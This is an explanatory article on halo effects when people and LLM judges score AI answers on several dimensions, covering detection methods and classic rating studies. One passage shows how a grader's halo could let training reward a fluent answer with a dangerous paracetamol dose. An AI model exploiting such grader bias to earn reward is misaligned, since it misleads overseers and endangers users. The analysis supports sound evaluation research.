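# Halo effects when people and language models grade AI answers on several dimensions

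## What a halo effect is and where AI answers are graded on several dimensions

A halo effect is a shift in the score for one quality caused by the grader's impression of another quality or of the thing as a whole. Psychologists have studied it in ratings of people since Edward Thorndike's 1920 work. It matters for artificial intelligence because people and language models now grade many AI answers, and often score the same answer separately on several qualities, or dimensions, such as correctness, safety, fluency or warmth.

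Suppose an adult with toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is safe in a day. The reply is sympathetic, clear and well organised, and it gives the limit as 8 grams. The usual adult maximum is 4 grams, and twice that can cause serious liver damage. Three graders might score the reply like this, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

| Dimension | Grader without a halo | Grader with a halo | Lenient grader |
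|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fluency | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Warmth | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The numbers are made up. The reply is a discordant answer, good on some dimensions and bad on others, and the grader without a halo scores it that way. The pleasant writing leads the grader with a halo to score correctness and safety two points higher each, so a dangerous reply is rated as middling. A halo effect can also run the other way, with an error lowering the score for good writing. A pharmacist who spots the 8 grams at once may give the prose a 2 for fluency even though it reads perfectly well.

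### Real correlation, leniency and a taste for style

The grader without a halo rightly gives both correctness and safety a 1, because a wrong dose is dangerous. These two dimensions are correlated in the answers themselves, whoever grades them. Older papers call this "true halo" and call the part that the rater adds "illusory halo". The name "true halo" is unfortunate because it involves no rating error. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, a study of examiners who mark German essays, start from the point that the correlation between two sets of scores is nearly always a mixture of the two. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relationship between them in job performance ratings, so the size of one can't be inferred from the size of the other. Because raw correlations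 between scores can include true halo, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, does not count them as evidence of halo on their own.

Halo is easier to detect between qualities that could hardly be related in reality. *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students' evaluation of teaching* (Michela, 2022) describes a survey in which Serra and McNeely added absurd questions to the usual ones about teaching. They asked students how likely the instructor was to have a pet tiger, for example, and whether the instructor's tears had magical healing powers. A combined score on the absurd questions correlated at 0.23 with the instructor's overall rating. A real relationship between these qualities seems unlikely to explain that correlation, though some of it might come from students who give high ratings on everything.

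Giving high scores on every dimension is leniency, an error separate from the halo effect. *Rater effects*, an editorial on rater errors, defines leniency as scores that are consistently too high compared with a group of raters or a benchmark, and severity as the opposite. In the table, the lenient grader adds a point to every dimension, so the three-point gap between correctness and fluency remains, whereas the halo closes most of it. A lenient grader would also add a point to a rude but correct reply, but a halo would not raise that reply's scores. The editorial also lists central tendency, the habit of scoring everything near the middle of the scale. A grader with this habit may give the paracetamol reply four 3s, which would look like a halo effect even though no impression of the reply had shaped the scores.

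A preference for good style is a different case and may not be an error. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine a model A that is factual but terse and a model B that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted answers. A voter who picks B because it is nicer to read has done what Arena asks, which is to choose the answer they prefer. Voters don't give a separate correctness score that style could distort. A halo effect occurs only if the style also made the voter believe that B was right, and we can't tell from a single vote whether it did.

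### Three accounts of how a halo arises

Fisicaro and Lance in 1990 distinguished three explanations for the halo effect in ratings of people, which Eckes and Jin summarise. These explanations lead to different expectations about how an answer that is fluent but false will be graded.

Under the general impression account, the grader forms a view of the whole performance, and this view directly affects every score. It might come from a first impression of someone's appearance or age. Michela draws on older work on appraisal to explain how this could happen. A rater who has already classed an employee as a "good worker" sees little need to collect more information, and may distort any new information to fit that label. Similarly, a grader who has decided by the second line that the paracetamol reply is good may never check the 8 grams. All the reply's scores should then move towards the overall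 view. If a rude remark at the end spoiled this view, the correctness score should drop too, although the remark has nothing to do with the dose.

The salient dimension account holds that one feature that stands out, such as legible handwriting in an essay or a strong voice in a speaking test, influences the scores on other dimensions. If fluency stands out, the correctness score should rise and fall with fluency, while the fluency score itself stays accurate. The rude remark should make little difference to the correctness score, because the prose is otherwise as smooth as before. The feature that stands out can vary with the grader. The pharmacist looks at the dose first, so the account predicts that this grader will give low marks on every dimension.

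Inadequate discrimination means that the grader does not distinguish between the criteria, which are the written definitions of the dimensions. Tiredness or unfamiliarity with the scoring guide can cause this. Someone who takes "correct" to mean roughly "well explained" will give the reply a 4 for both correctness and fluency and notice no conflict. This should affect the dimensions less evenly than a general impression does, because graders merge dimensions with similar definitions but still separate ones that nobody would confuse, such as correctness and warmth. Clearer definitions should also help more here than against the other two mechanisms.

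In ratings of people, the general impression account has done best. When Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro compared the three accounts as causal models, it explained the errors better than the other two. Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994), in *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, then set up rating conditions to bring out the other two forms of halo, but only general-impression halo appeared. They concluded that halo is a single phenomenon. The absence of the other two forms is limited support for that conclusion, since the conditions may have been too weak to produce them. The result also does not settle how people or language models grade a chatbot's reply.

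The wording of a criterion also matters. Cooper held in a 1981 review, which Michela relies on here, that halo should be smallest for concrete, specific items. A grader's overall impression can affect the answer to "How accurate is the reply?" much more than the answer to "Does the reply give a daily maximum of 4 grams?"

In their 1993 review, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt judged every major element of the standard definition to be wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo is common and that it does harm. They proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because nobody had properly separated the rater's error from real correlation. They have a point about harm. Michela notes their argument that a supervisor who knows the job and the worker well may have an overall impression that improves the separate scores.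 He does not think this applies to students, whose impressions of a teacher can depend on the weather or on the marks they got. Whether halo does harm therefore depends on what the overall impression is based on, and for AI answers it may be based on the formatting.

### Who grades AI answers, and how

The graders are paid annotators, experts, ordinary users and, increasingly, language models. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to grade text. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical properties for it to grade. The reference scores that researchers use to check graders do not always come from people. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of LLM judges, notes that trained annotators labelled the HelpSteer2 dataset, HelpSteer3 consists of human choices between pairs of answers, and GPT-4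 labelled UltraFeedback.

Numerical scales are the most familiar format, and some leave more room for halo effects than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt that asks the judge for a single score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. That score can't show whether a response's clarity made it seem more accurate. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) has its judges score HelpSteer2 answers from 0 to 4 on one attribute at a time, and tells them to stick strictly to that criterion and not evaluate "in general". This instruction is meant to keep a general impression out of the score, but whether judges can follow it has to be tested.

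In pairwise grading, a judge or voter picks the better of two answers. They usually make one choice per pair, as on Arena, but they can also make one choice per dimension. For example, a prompt in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) has the model choose A or B on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The prompt describes these five dimensions as independent, but the model makes all five choices in a single call, so this is joint grading. In separate grading, a model grades each dimension in its own call, and a person grades each one in its own sitting.

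A rubric is the written list of criteria and score levels that a grader follows. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey the use of rubrics with language models and sort them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, as in the paracetamol table, and an atomic rubric breaks quality down into yes/no checks. They also define a good rubric as one whose criteria are mutually independent. Even when the criteria are distinct as written, a halo effect can keep the grader from scoring them independently.

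The largest expert-written example they describe is HealthBench, a test of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria for 5,000 dialogues. HealthBench also has a file for checking graders, which holds 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 model responses, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). That study applied 41,180 HealthBench-style criteria, a median of 12 per summary, to 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 29,000 of the criteria described content that a summary should contain, and about 12,000 described content that it should avoid. The language model GPT-4.1 graded the summaries, with a separate request for each criterion.

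*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran its judges both on one criterion at a time and on the whole rubric at once. It treated the one-at-a-time results as primary because of research on halo effects in human raters and related findings on LLM judges.

For a language model, "impression" is only shorthand for any features of the text that affect a score they shouldn't. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, give an example from the model Llama 3.3 70B, which had to grade a news summary on relevance alone. In its rationale, the written reasons it gave before the score, the model correctly listed missing facts about a football coach's second dismissal. But it also wrote that the summary was "somewhat disjointed and lacks a clear narrative flow", which is a criticism of coherence, and coherence had its own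 score. This doesn't prove that the relevance score was affected, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced the score. It does look like the mixing-up of criteria that the inadequate discrimination account describes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports a broader version of the problem, in which judges conflate surface features with substantive quality.

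### What the grades are for

Developers and the public use grades to rank models. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings in chess. Each AI model gets a strength β, and the estimated chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths. To separate out style, Li and colleagues added a term for it:

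P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is how strongly that difference influences voters. For length, z starts from the difference in word-pieces divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 word-pieces counts for much less between 500 and 520 than between 20 and 40. Headings, bold text and lists have their own terms. Length had the strongest influence. With style held constant, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues caution that longer answers may also have more substance, for example when they show their reasoning step by step. In such cases the correlation between length and quality is real. In 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method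 to emojis and emotional tone.

Grades are also used to train models. Arena wrote in 2024 that developers optimise most language models with an LLM judge or a reward model (a model that predicts human preference) in place of people. Public votes can also influence training quite directly. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the Llama 4 version Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Chen and colleagues describe how rubrics have spread from evaluation into reinforcement learning, where the criteria supply the reward. Rubrics are attractive partly because several scores should be harder to game than one. Li and Chaturvedi point out that this benefit shrinks if the judge does not distinguish between the dimensions, because the scores then collapse towards a single overall grade.

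The paracetamol example shows how that could go wrong. A second reply might be curt and clumsy but right. A grader with no halo effect gives it 5 each for correctness and safety and 2 each for fluency and warmth. If the reward is the plain average of the four scores, this reply earns 3.5 and the pleasant wrong one earns 2.5. With a halo effect, the pleasant reply's correctness and safety scores rise to 3, as in the table, and it earns 3.5. If the clumsy reply's correctness and safety scores drop to 4, it earns 3. The wrong reply then earns more than the right one, and training that makes high-reward answers more frequent will favour the wrong dose.

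The pharmacist's halo would not reverse the ranking. If the mistaken 8 grams lowers the pleasant reply's fluency and warmth scores to 2, that reply gets 1.5, still below the correct one. But the fluency score is wrong, and a developer who trusts it will try to fix prose that had no problems.

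## How to tell a halo from dimensions that really go together

Correct answers are often well written too, so even an accurate grader's scores for correctness and writing will correlate. A high correlation therefore does not prove a halo. Better evidence comes from methods such as experiments that change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone.

An invented judge with a known halo makes the methods easier to compare. Take a large set of answers whose true correctness c and fluency f are standardised, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the two correlate at 0.30. The judge scores fluency exactly, but what it reports as correctness is

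r = 0.7c + 0.3f

The variance of r is 0.7² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.706, so its standard deviation is 0.84. Its covariance with fluency is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 = 0.51. Dividing 0.51 by 0.84 gives a correlation of 0.61 between the two reported scores, about twice the true correlation of 0.30. Yet the covariance of r with true correctness is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79, so reported correctness still correlates with true correctness at 0.94, which would more than satisfy a developer who checked only that figure.

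| Answer | True correctness | Fluency | Reported correctness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and fluent | +2 | +2 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Right but clumsy | +2 | −2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Wrong but fluent | −2 | +2 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Wrong and clumsy | −2 | −2 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Slightly weak on both | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The error, r − c = 0.3(f − c), is zero when the two qualities match and grows with the distance between them. The fluent answer that is badly wrong gets −0.8, the same score as one that is slightly weak on both. If both qualities follow a normal distribution, only about one answer in a hundred is more than a standard deviation below average in correctness and more than a standard deviation above it in fluency. The halo therefore has little effect on overall agreement and shows up mainly in answers whose two qualities differ widely.

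### Raw correlation

The simplest index of halo is the average correlation between a grader's scores on different dimensions. Eckes and Jin mention another common index, the spread of one performance's scores across the criteria, which a halo should narrow. Neither index separates halo from real correlation. A correlation of 0.61 could come from the invented judge, or from an accurate judge grading answers whose correctness and fluency really correlate at 0.61.

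The correlation also doesn't show which score influenced the other. A judge that scored correctness exactly and reported fluency as 0.7f + 0.3c would also produce 0.61. Differences in leniency between graders also create correlation in pooled scores, even if no grader has a halo.

A raw correlation between ratings may be a poor guide to the real correlation between the qualities being rated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how closely the qualities on show went together. The real correlation had only a small effect on the correlation between the ratings, and only extreme differences between the tapes produced reliable differences in the ratings. So two sets of ratings may have similar correlations even when the real correlations are very different.

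Low correlations between scores don't rule out a halo either. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) discusses several studies that found the reverse of a halo, with ratings less correlated than the real qualities. Its causal model implies that this can happen even when a halo is raising the correlations between ratings. Random error is one possible cause. In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012), two essay markers' scores for the same quality correlated at only 0.39 to 0.55. If the invented judge's two scores each had a reliability of 0.45, with independent errors, their correlation would drop from 0.61 to about 0.27, below the real correlation of 0.30, even though the halo was as strong as before.

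Published halo figures may not all measure the same thing. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained that studies defined "halo" differently and used different statistics to measure it, and Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, still found no agreed definition.

### Comparison with reference scores

Reference scores give an outside estimate of how strongly the dimensions really go together, which a raw correlation can't. Balzer and Sulsky suggested collecting expert ratings and comparing the correlations between dimensions in those ratings with the correlations in the ratings being checked. This works well for the invented judge, because perfect reference scores would have a correlation of 0.30, while the judge's scores have one of 0.61. But experts cost money, and Eckes and Jin point out that their ratings may show a halo effect too.

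Lai and colleagues estimated the real correlation between traits without experts, by having different people score each trait. Four groups of 40 markers each scored one trait (development, organisation, voice or conventions) of 2,000 school essays. A fifth group scored all four. Correlations between traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when separate groups scored them and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same markers scored them all. For each pair of traits, the difference was 16 to 24 per cent of the higher correlation. The markers were not randomly assigned to groups, though the groups agreed with one another about equally often.

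That excess is probably an underestimate of the halo. A marker who scores only organisation still reads the whole essay and can form an opinion of it. Lai and colleagues fitted a model with separate factors for the four traits and the two ways of scoring, and found shared variance even among markers who had each scored a single trait. The two scoring factors correlated at 0.91. If the same feature of an essay sways all markers, giving each trait to a different person does not remove the effect. The shared variance might also come from real quality that the four trait factors missed.

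Many evaluations of LLM judges use reference scores more crudely, checking only whether the judge agrees with people on each dimension. The invented judge passes, because its correctness scores correlate at 0.94 with the reference scores for correctness. Xiao and colleagues found in 2023 that a model's scores for one dimension of a summary could correlate more with human scores for another dimension. A stricter check, then, is whether a judge's scores for each dimension correlate most with human scores for that same dimension. The invented judge would pass this too, since its correctness scores correlate at 0.61 with fluency. But Li and Chaturvedi argue that a judge can pass this check and still fail to score the dimensions independently.

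It is better to use the same data to check whether the judge's errors on correctness follow fluency. A regression that predicts reported correctness from true correctness and fluency would recover the invented judge's weights, 0.7 and 0.3. If the reference scores are accurate, any weight on fluency is a sign of halo. Noisy reference scores can make a halo appear where there is none. Suppose a judge reports true correctness exactly, but the reference scores for correctness contain as much random error as real variation. The regression would give fluency a weight of 0.16, because fluency correlates with true correctness and so helps to predict the part of it that the reference scores miss.

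Sorting answers by a noisy reference score causes a similar problem. The lowest-scored answers include many that scored too low by chance, so an accurate judge will seem generous to them. *LLM Judges as Raters* faced this problem when testing whether models were more lenient with weak essays than with strong ones. For its English essays, it sorted by one human rater's scores and compared the models with a second rater, whose errors were independent of the sorting. The pattern held on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other. This method would work equally well for halo as for severity, with one person's scores used to pick out the discordant answers and another's used as the standard.

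### Residual halo

Many-facet Rasch measurement, a statistical model from educational testing, offers a way to look for halo without a separate set of trusted scores. It treats graders as measuring instruments, just as it treats test questions, in the words of *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects*. A score then depends on three things: how good the answer is, how severe the grader is and how hard it is to do well on the criterion. For each step up the scale, the basic model has

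log(P_k / P_k−1) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the grader gives a score of k, and P_k−1 is the probability of the score just below. The answer's quality is θ, the grader's severity is α, the criterion's difficulty is δ, and τ_k is the added difficulty of moving from k−1 to k. When the right-hand side is zero, the two scores are equally likely. Each additional unit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher score over the lower one by about 2.7.

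Calibration means estimating these quantities from a table of scores. If one grader marks everything low, the model assigns that grader a higher α rather than lower quality to the answers. If almost every answer does well on fluency, fluency gets a low δ. The model can then be used to calculate the expected score from any grader on any criterion for any answer.

The residual is the actual score minus the expected score. Suppose the model predicts that a grader will give an answer 3.4 for correctness and 4.5 for fluency, with a typical scatter of half a point, and the grader gives 4 and 5. Dividing each residual by the scatter gives standardised residuals of +1.2 and +1.0. If this grader's residuals for correctness and fluency rise and fall together across many answers, something other than quality, severity and difficulty links the two scores. Residual halo is the average correlation between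 residuals over all pairs of criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* scored its Brazilian essays on five criteria, which makes ten pairs.

The unexplained link can arise without a halo. The model assumes that each answer has a single overall quality, but the paracetamol reply had sound prose and a dangerous dose. An accurate grader will score that reply lower than the model predicts on both correctness and safety, so across many such replies the two residuals will correlate. The basic model also assumes that a grader is equally severe throughout, which *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* describes as unlikely. A grader who is in a milder mood for some answers will score them higher on every dimension, which also makes the residuals correlate.

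The model can also remove too much. *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* objected to an earlier method that statistically removed an overall rating from each separate score, because the method assumed that specific qualities should be unrelated to overall performance and inevitably removed some real differences between the people rated. In an extreme case, a grader scores two dimensions with equal spread, and the overall rating is their average. Removing that rating leaves one score as far above the average as the other is below, so the remainders correlate at −1 however accurate the grader was.

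The distortion shrinks with more scores per answer, but zero is still not quite the right baseline. Wendy Yen suggested adding 1/(L − 1) to a correlation between raw residuals, where L is the number of items on the test, according to *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items* in the manual for Winsteps, a widely used Rasch program. That adds 0.25 for a test of five items and 0.02 for one of fifty.

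Changing the set of graders in the calibration can change the result far more. *LLM Judges as Raters* calculated residual halo for the trained human raters of two sets of English school essays. The values ranged from .00 to .26 when the calibration used only the human scores, and from .36 to .59 for the same raters when it also included the models' scores. This is probably because θ came entirely from the humans in the human-only calibration, so any impression they shared counted as the quality of the essay. When the models were added, they outnumbered the humans and largely determined θ, so any impression that only the humans shared ended up in the humans' residuals.

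A residual halo value is therefore informative only when compared with others from the same calibration, and values from studies with different graders or different essays cannot be compared. The study first compared models and people that had graded different essays, and the result reversed when it put both in one calibration. Even within one calibration, a halo shared by all the graders may be mistaken for quality.

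Fit statistics, another Rasch-based sign of halo, summarise how far a grader's scores stray from the model. They are hard to interpret because a halo can shift them in either direction. Eckes and Jin explain that a halo makes scores too regular when the criteria are about equally difficult, and too irregular when their difficulties differ widely.

Jin and Chiu's mixture model, which Eckes and Jin set out, sorts raters into two classes. Normal raters treat some criteria as harder than others, while halo raters treat them all as equally hard. In simulations, the model classified over 99 per cent of raters correctly, but real halos may be less complete than simulated ones. The model would probably miss the invented judge, because the halo doesn't change its average correctness score and so doesn't make correctness look easier or harder.

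### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi devised CorrGap for LLM judges, and it makes direct use of the lesson from the invented judge. It compares how well a judge agrees with reference scores on answers whose dimensions agree and on answers whose dimensions disagree. For one target dimension i, such as correctness, the calculation goes like this:

1. Turn every reference score into a percentile among all the answers' scores on that dimension. A raw 4 may be ordinary for fluency and rare for correctness, so raw scores are a poor guide to whether two dimensions match.
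2. For each answer, measure how far the target is from the average of the other dimensions: Δ = |p_i − mean(p_k)|, where p_i is the target's percentile and the p_k are the others. If the paracetamol reply is at the 5th percentile for correctness and safety and the 80th for fluency and warmth, its Δ for correctness is |5 − 55| = 50.
3. Take all the answers with the same reference score on the target. Put the half with the larger Δ in the "disagree" group and the other half in the "agree" group. Repeat this for every reference score.
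4. Correlate the judge's scores with the reference scores in each group and take the difference:

CorrGap_i = |corr(agree) − corr(disagree)|

The third step gives both groups the same mix of good and bad answers on the target dimension. Correlations depend on how spread out the scores are, so without this step one group could have a lower correlation only because its answers were more alike in quality. Li and Chaturvedi split the answers at random 1,000 times, with the same control on reference scores, to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce.

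The same kind of split reveals the halo in the invented judge's scores. For each value of c, suppose we divide the answers into the half whose fluency is closest to c and the half whose fluency is furthest from it. Reported correctness correlates with true correctness at about 0.99 in the close half and 0.89 in the far half. The gap of 0.10 is 10 on Li and Chaturvedi's scale, which multiplies correlations by 100. A judge that reported c exactly would have a gap of zero.

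The validation of CorrGap compared a general judge with FactScore, chosen because it should have almost no halo. FactScore breaks a summary into small factual claims and counts how many the source document supports, so fluent or well-organised prose has little chance to influence the result. The general judge writes an analysis and then gives a score. Both judges scored the factual consistency of news summaries, using the same three language models.

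| Language model | CorrGap, fact-by-fact scorer | CorrGap, general judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.0 | 22.4 |

All three gaps for the general judge were statistically significant, but none for the fact-by-fact scorer were. When Li and Chaturvedi left out the control in step 3, the fact-by-fact scorer's gap rose to 8.4 with Gemma and 11.5 with Qwen, and both became significant. This validation covers only one dimension of one kind of text, and it relies on the reasonable assumption that FactScore is nearly free of halo.

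Another test used synthetic judges, made by altering human scores. Some alterations were random: they added a point, subtracted a point or left the score alone. Others imitated a halo by adding a point if the text did better on the other dimensions than on the target, and subtracting one otherwise. The average p-value was 24 per cent with random alterations only, 4.7 per cent when a third of the scores had the halo, and 0.1 per cent when all of them did. On the smallest dataset, 140 summaries of reviews, the average p-value was 14.6 per cent with a halo in a third of the scores, so CorrGap can easily miss a moderate halo in a small sample.

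This is weaker evidence than the comparison with FactScore, because the synthetic halo was created using the same percentile comparison that CorrGap uses to sort texts. The 24 per cent is also lower than expected. P-values should average about 50 per cent when there is no halo, so the test may produce false positives more often than its nominal rate of 5 per cent.

Step 2 can also miss disagreements between dimensions, because it averages the other dimensions and opposite extremes can cancel out. An answer at the 50th percentile for correctness, the 90th for fluency and the 10th for warmth has a Δ of zero and goes into the "agree" group. A judge swayed only by fluency would overrate its correctness, and CorrGap would include that error in the group that was supposed to be easy.

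CorrGap's main weakness is that it depends on reference scores from people. Random errors might be more common in the "disagree" group, since an annotator's slip on one dimension is enough to put an ordinary text there. Even an accurate judge would then agree less with the reference scores in that group. The annotators might also show a halo effect themselves.

Li and Chaturvedi found that annotators agreed with one another to a similar extent in the two groups. They reasoned that a strong halo would affect some annotators more than others, and so would lower agreement in the "disagree" group. The similar agreement is good evidence against a concentration of random errors and some evidence against a halo that varies from person to person. It cannot rule out a halo that all the annotators share, because if they all found a fluent summary more accurate than it is, they would still agree on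 its score.

Shared halos are plausible. Eckes and Jin cite Marais and Andrich's term for them, the "common rater halo effect", in which the same features of a performance influence all raters alike. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes an older study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly but still showed halo and leniency.

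If a judge and the annotators share a halo, CorrGap could be lower for that judge than for one with no halo. Suppose the annotators' correctness scores are 0.7c + 0.3f, like those of the invented judge. A judge with the same halo matches the reference scores on every answer and has a CorrGap of zero. A judge with no halo, which reports c, departs from the reference scores on the discordant answers and has a CorrGap of about 0.06 when the answers are split as before. The annotators would still pass the agreement check. A low CorrGap therefore means only that a judge matches the annotators about as well on discordant answers as on others, and the annotators' scores may include a halo.

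### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can avoid the problem with an experiment that produces the discordant answer on purpose. They take an answer, change one feature that has no bearing on the target dimension, and have both versions graded on that dimension. The target quality is the same in both versions, so their scores should be the same too, and any difference between the average scores is an effect of the changed feature.

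Suppose a false and clumsy answer has c = −2 and f = −2, and the invented judge gives it −2.0 for correctness. An editor then rewrites the prose until f = +2 without changing any claims, and the judge gives it −0.8. The correctness score rises by 1.2 when fluency rises by 4, which recovers the weight of 0.3 exactly. The calculation doesn't require the real correlation between c and f or a human score for correctness. A halo shared by every annotator can't hide the effect, because the calculation compares two scores from the same judge.

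An experiment can also show which score influences the other, which correlations alone can't. Changing only the prose of the paracetamol reply tests whether fluency affects the correctness score, while changing only "8 grams" to "4 grams" tests whether the error affects the fluency score, as it did for the pharmacist. Adding a rude last line tests the general impression account against the salient dimension account.

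All this depends on changing one dimension without changing the others, which is hard. An editor who smooths a clumsy sentence may also remove an ambiguity about the dose, making the answer actually more correct. Li and Chaturvedi give this difficulty as a reason for preferring CorrGap. Each dimension needs its own kind of edit, and for some, such as the relevance of a summary, a suitable one is hard to find, because removing irrelevant material also shortens the summary and may improve its coherence. A researcher can ask people who don't know the purpose of the experiment to confirm that both versions state the same facts. Checking the claims one by one is safer than asking for an overall correctness score, which could itself be affected by the halo.

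If a rubric defines correctness to include stating the dose clearly, clearer prose should raise the correctness score, and the increase is not a halo effect. A language model may also grade the same text differently on two runs, so the experiment needs repeated gradings of each version, or enough pairs of answers for the random differences to average out. Human graders should each be randomly assigned only one of the two versions, because someone who sees both could guess what the experiment is about.

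Even a clean result applies only to the change that the researcher made. Rewriting terrible prose into excellent prose may shift correctness scores by a point, but if the answers that a developer grades are all fluent, this halo would hardly affect their ranking. CorrGap and the other correlational methods use naturally occurring answers, so they are better at showing whether a judge has trouble with the answers it normally grades, but they can't show that a halo is the cause.

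## Studies of people rating workers and marking essays

Experiments on rating people and marking essays show that an impression can shift a score without the rater noticing. How much harm this does is less clear, because a good overall impression of a worker or an essay often contains information about the separate qualities being scored.

### Thorndike's aviation cadets

Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, but Kim (2020), in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing*, traces the idea back to Wells, who observed in 1907 that people judging American authors tended to treat separate literary qualities as general merit.

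Thorndike studied ratings from the army, including one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets on several qualities. The judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character, according to the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*. Thorndike also found an average correlation of 0.67 between ratings of ability as an officer and as a flyer.

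A correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and physique looks far too high, but Thorndike could not show by how much because his only measure of either quality was the judge's opinion. An intelligence test and a physical examination of the same cadets would have given him a real correlation to compare with 0.51. It is hard even to guess the real correlations for the other pairs, because intelligent people may make better leaders, and steady judgement helps both an officer and a pilot. The order of the judge's three correlations also means little, because with 137 cadets each has a margin of error of about ±0.1.

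Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, described another way such correlations can arise. A football player may like hearty men and find a muscular build handsome, while a drama student likes wit and prefers a lean look. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men tend to be lean, each student's ratings of likeability and looks will correlate, although neither judgement has influenced the other. Similarly, someone grading chatbots could give correlated scores for "clarity" and "helpfulness" because they prefer short answers on both. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that only an experiment could demonstrate a halo effect.

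### A cold lecturer and an attractive author

Most experiments before Nisbett and Wilson's had shown only that people use an impression to guess at what they can't observe. For example, people who see only a photograph of an attractive stranger guess that the stranger has a pleasant personality. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether an impression could also change how people judge something they can observe directly.

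A group of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched a seven-minute filmed interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly pronounced accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and said he encouraged discussion because he found the give and take stimulating. The other half saw a version in which he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

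Students who saw the warm version liked the instructor more than those who saw the cold version, by 5.48 to 3.18 on an eight-point scale. They also found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing. The published test statistics correspond to differences of roughly 0.9, 0.75 and 0.7 standard deviations, about half the size of the difference in liking. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, while the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

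The instructor might have smiled more when he was playing the warm part. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. This is reassuring, but so small a group could have missed a moderate difference. Without sound, the students also couldn't tell whether he softened his accent or spoke differently in the warm version.

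The result is also hard to apply to qualities such as correctness. The students rated how appealing or irritating they would find each characteristic if they took a course from this man. An accent may really become more irritating when it belongs to someone unpleasant, so there is no right answer to check these ratings against.

Most students did not realize they had been swayed. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking the instructor had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. They asked another 56 the reverse question, whether his characteristics had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of those traits. In interviews afterwards, most students stuck to their denials, some heatedly. One woman insisted that she had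 judged his appearance before he began talking.

The students' mistake is understandable, because each saw only one version and couldn't notice that the same accent sounded better when the man was friendlier. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that the students who saw the cold version may have been partly right, if his looks and accent were unattractive to begin with. Even so, a grader's claim that style didn't affect the grade is poor evidence that it didn't.

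Landy and Sigall's 1974 experiment is closer to the grading of AI answers, because the participants marked a text. According to Hill (1974), male students evaluated essays that came with a photograph of the supposed author, either an attractive or an unattractive woman. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Halo effect*, there were 60 undergraduates, some of whom got a good essay and some a poor one. Essays got substantially higher marks with the attractive photograph, and Nisbett and Wilson report that the effect was especially strong for the poor essay. In later, similar experiments, male judges again favoured the attractive woman, but female judges did not, and good looks made no difference for male authors.

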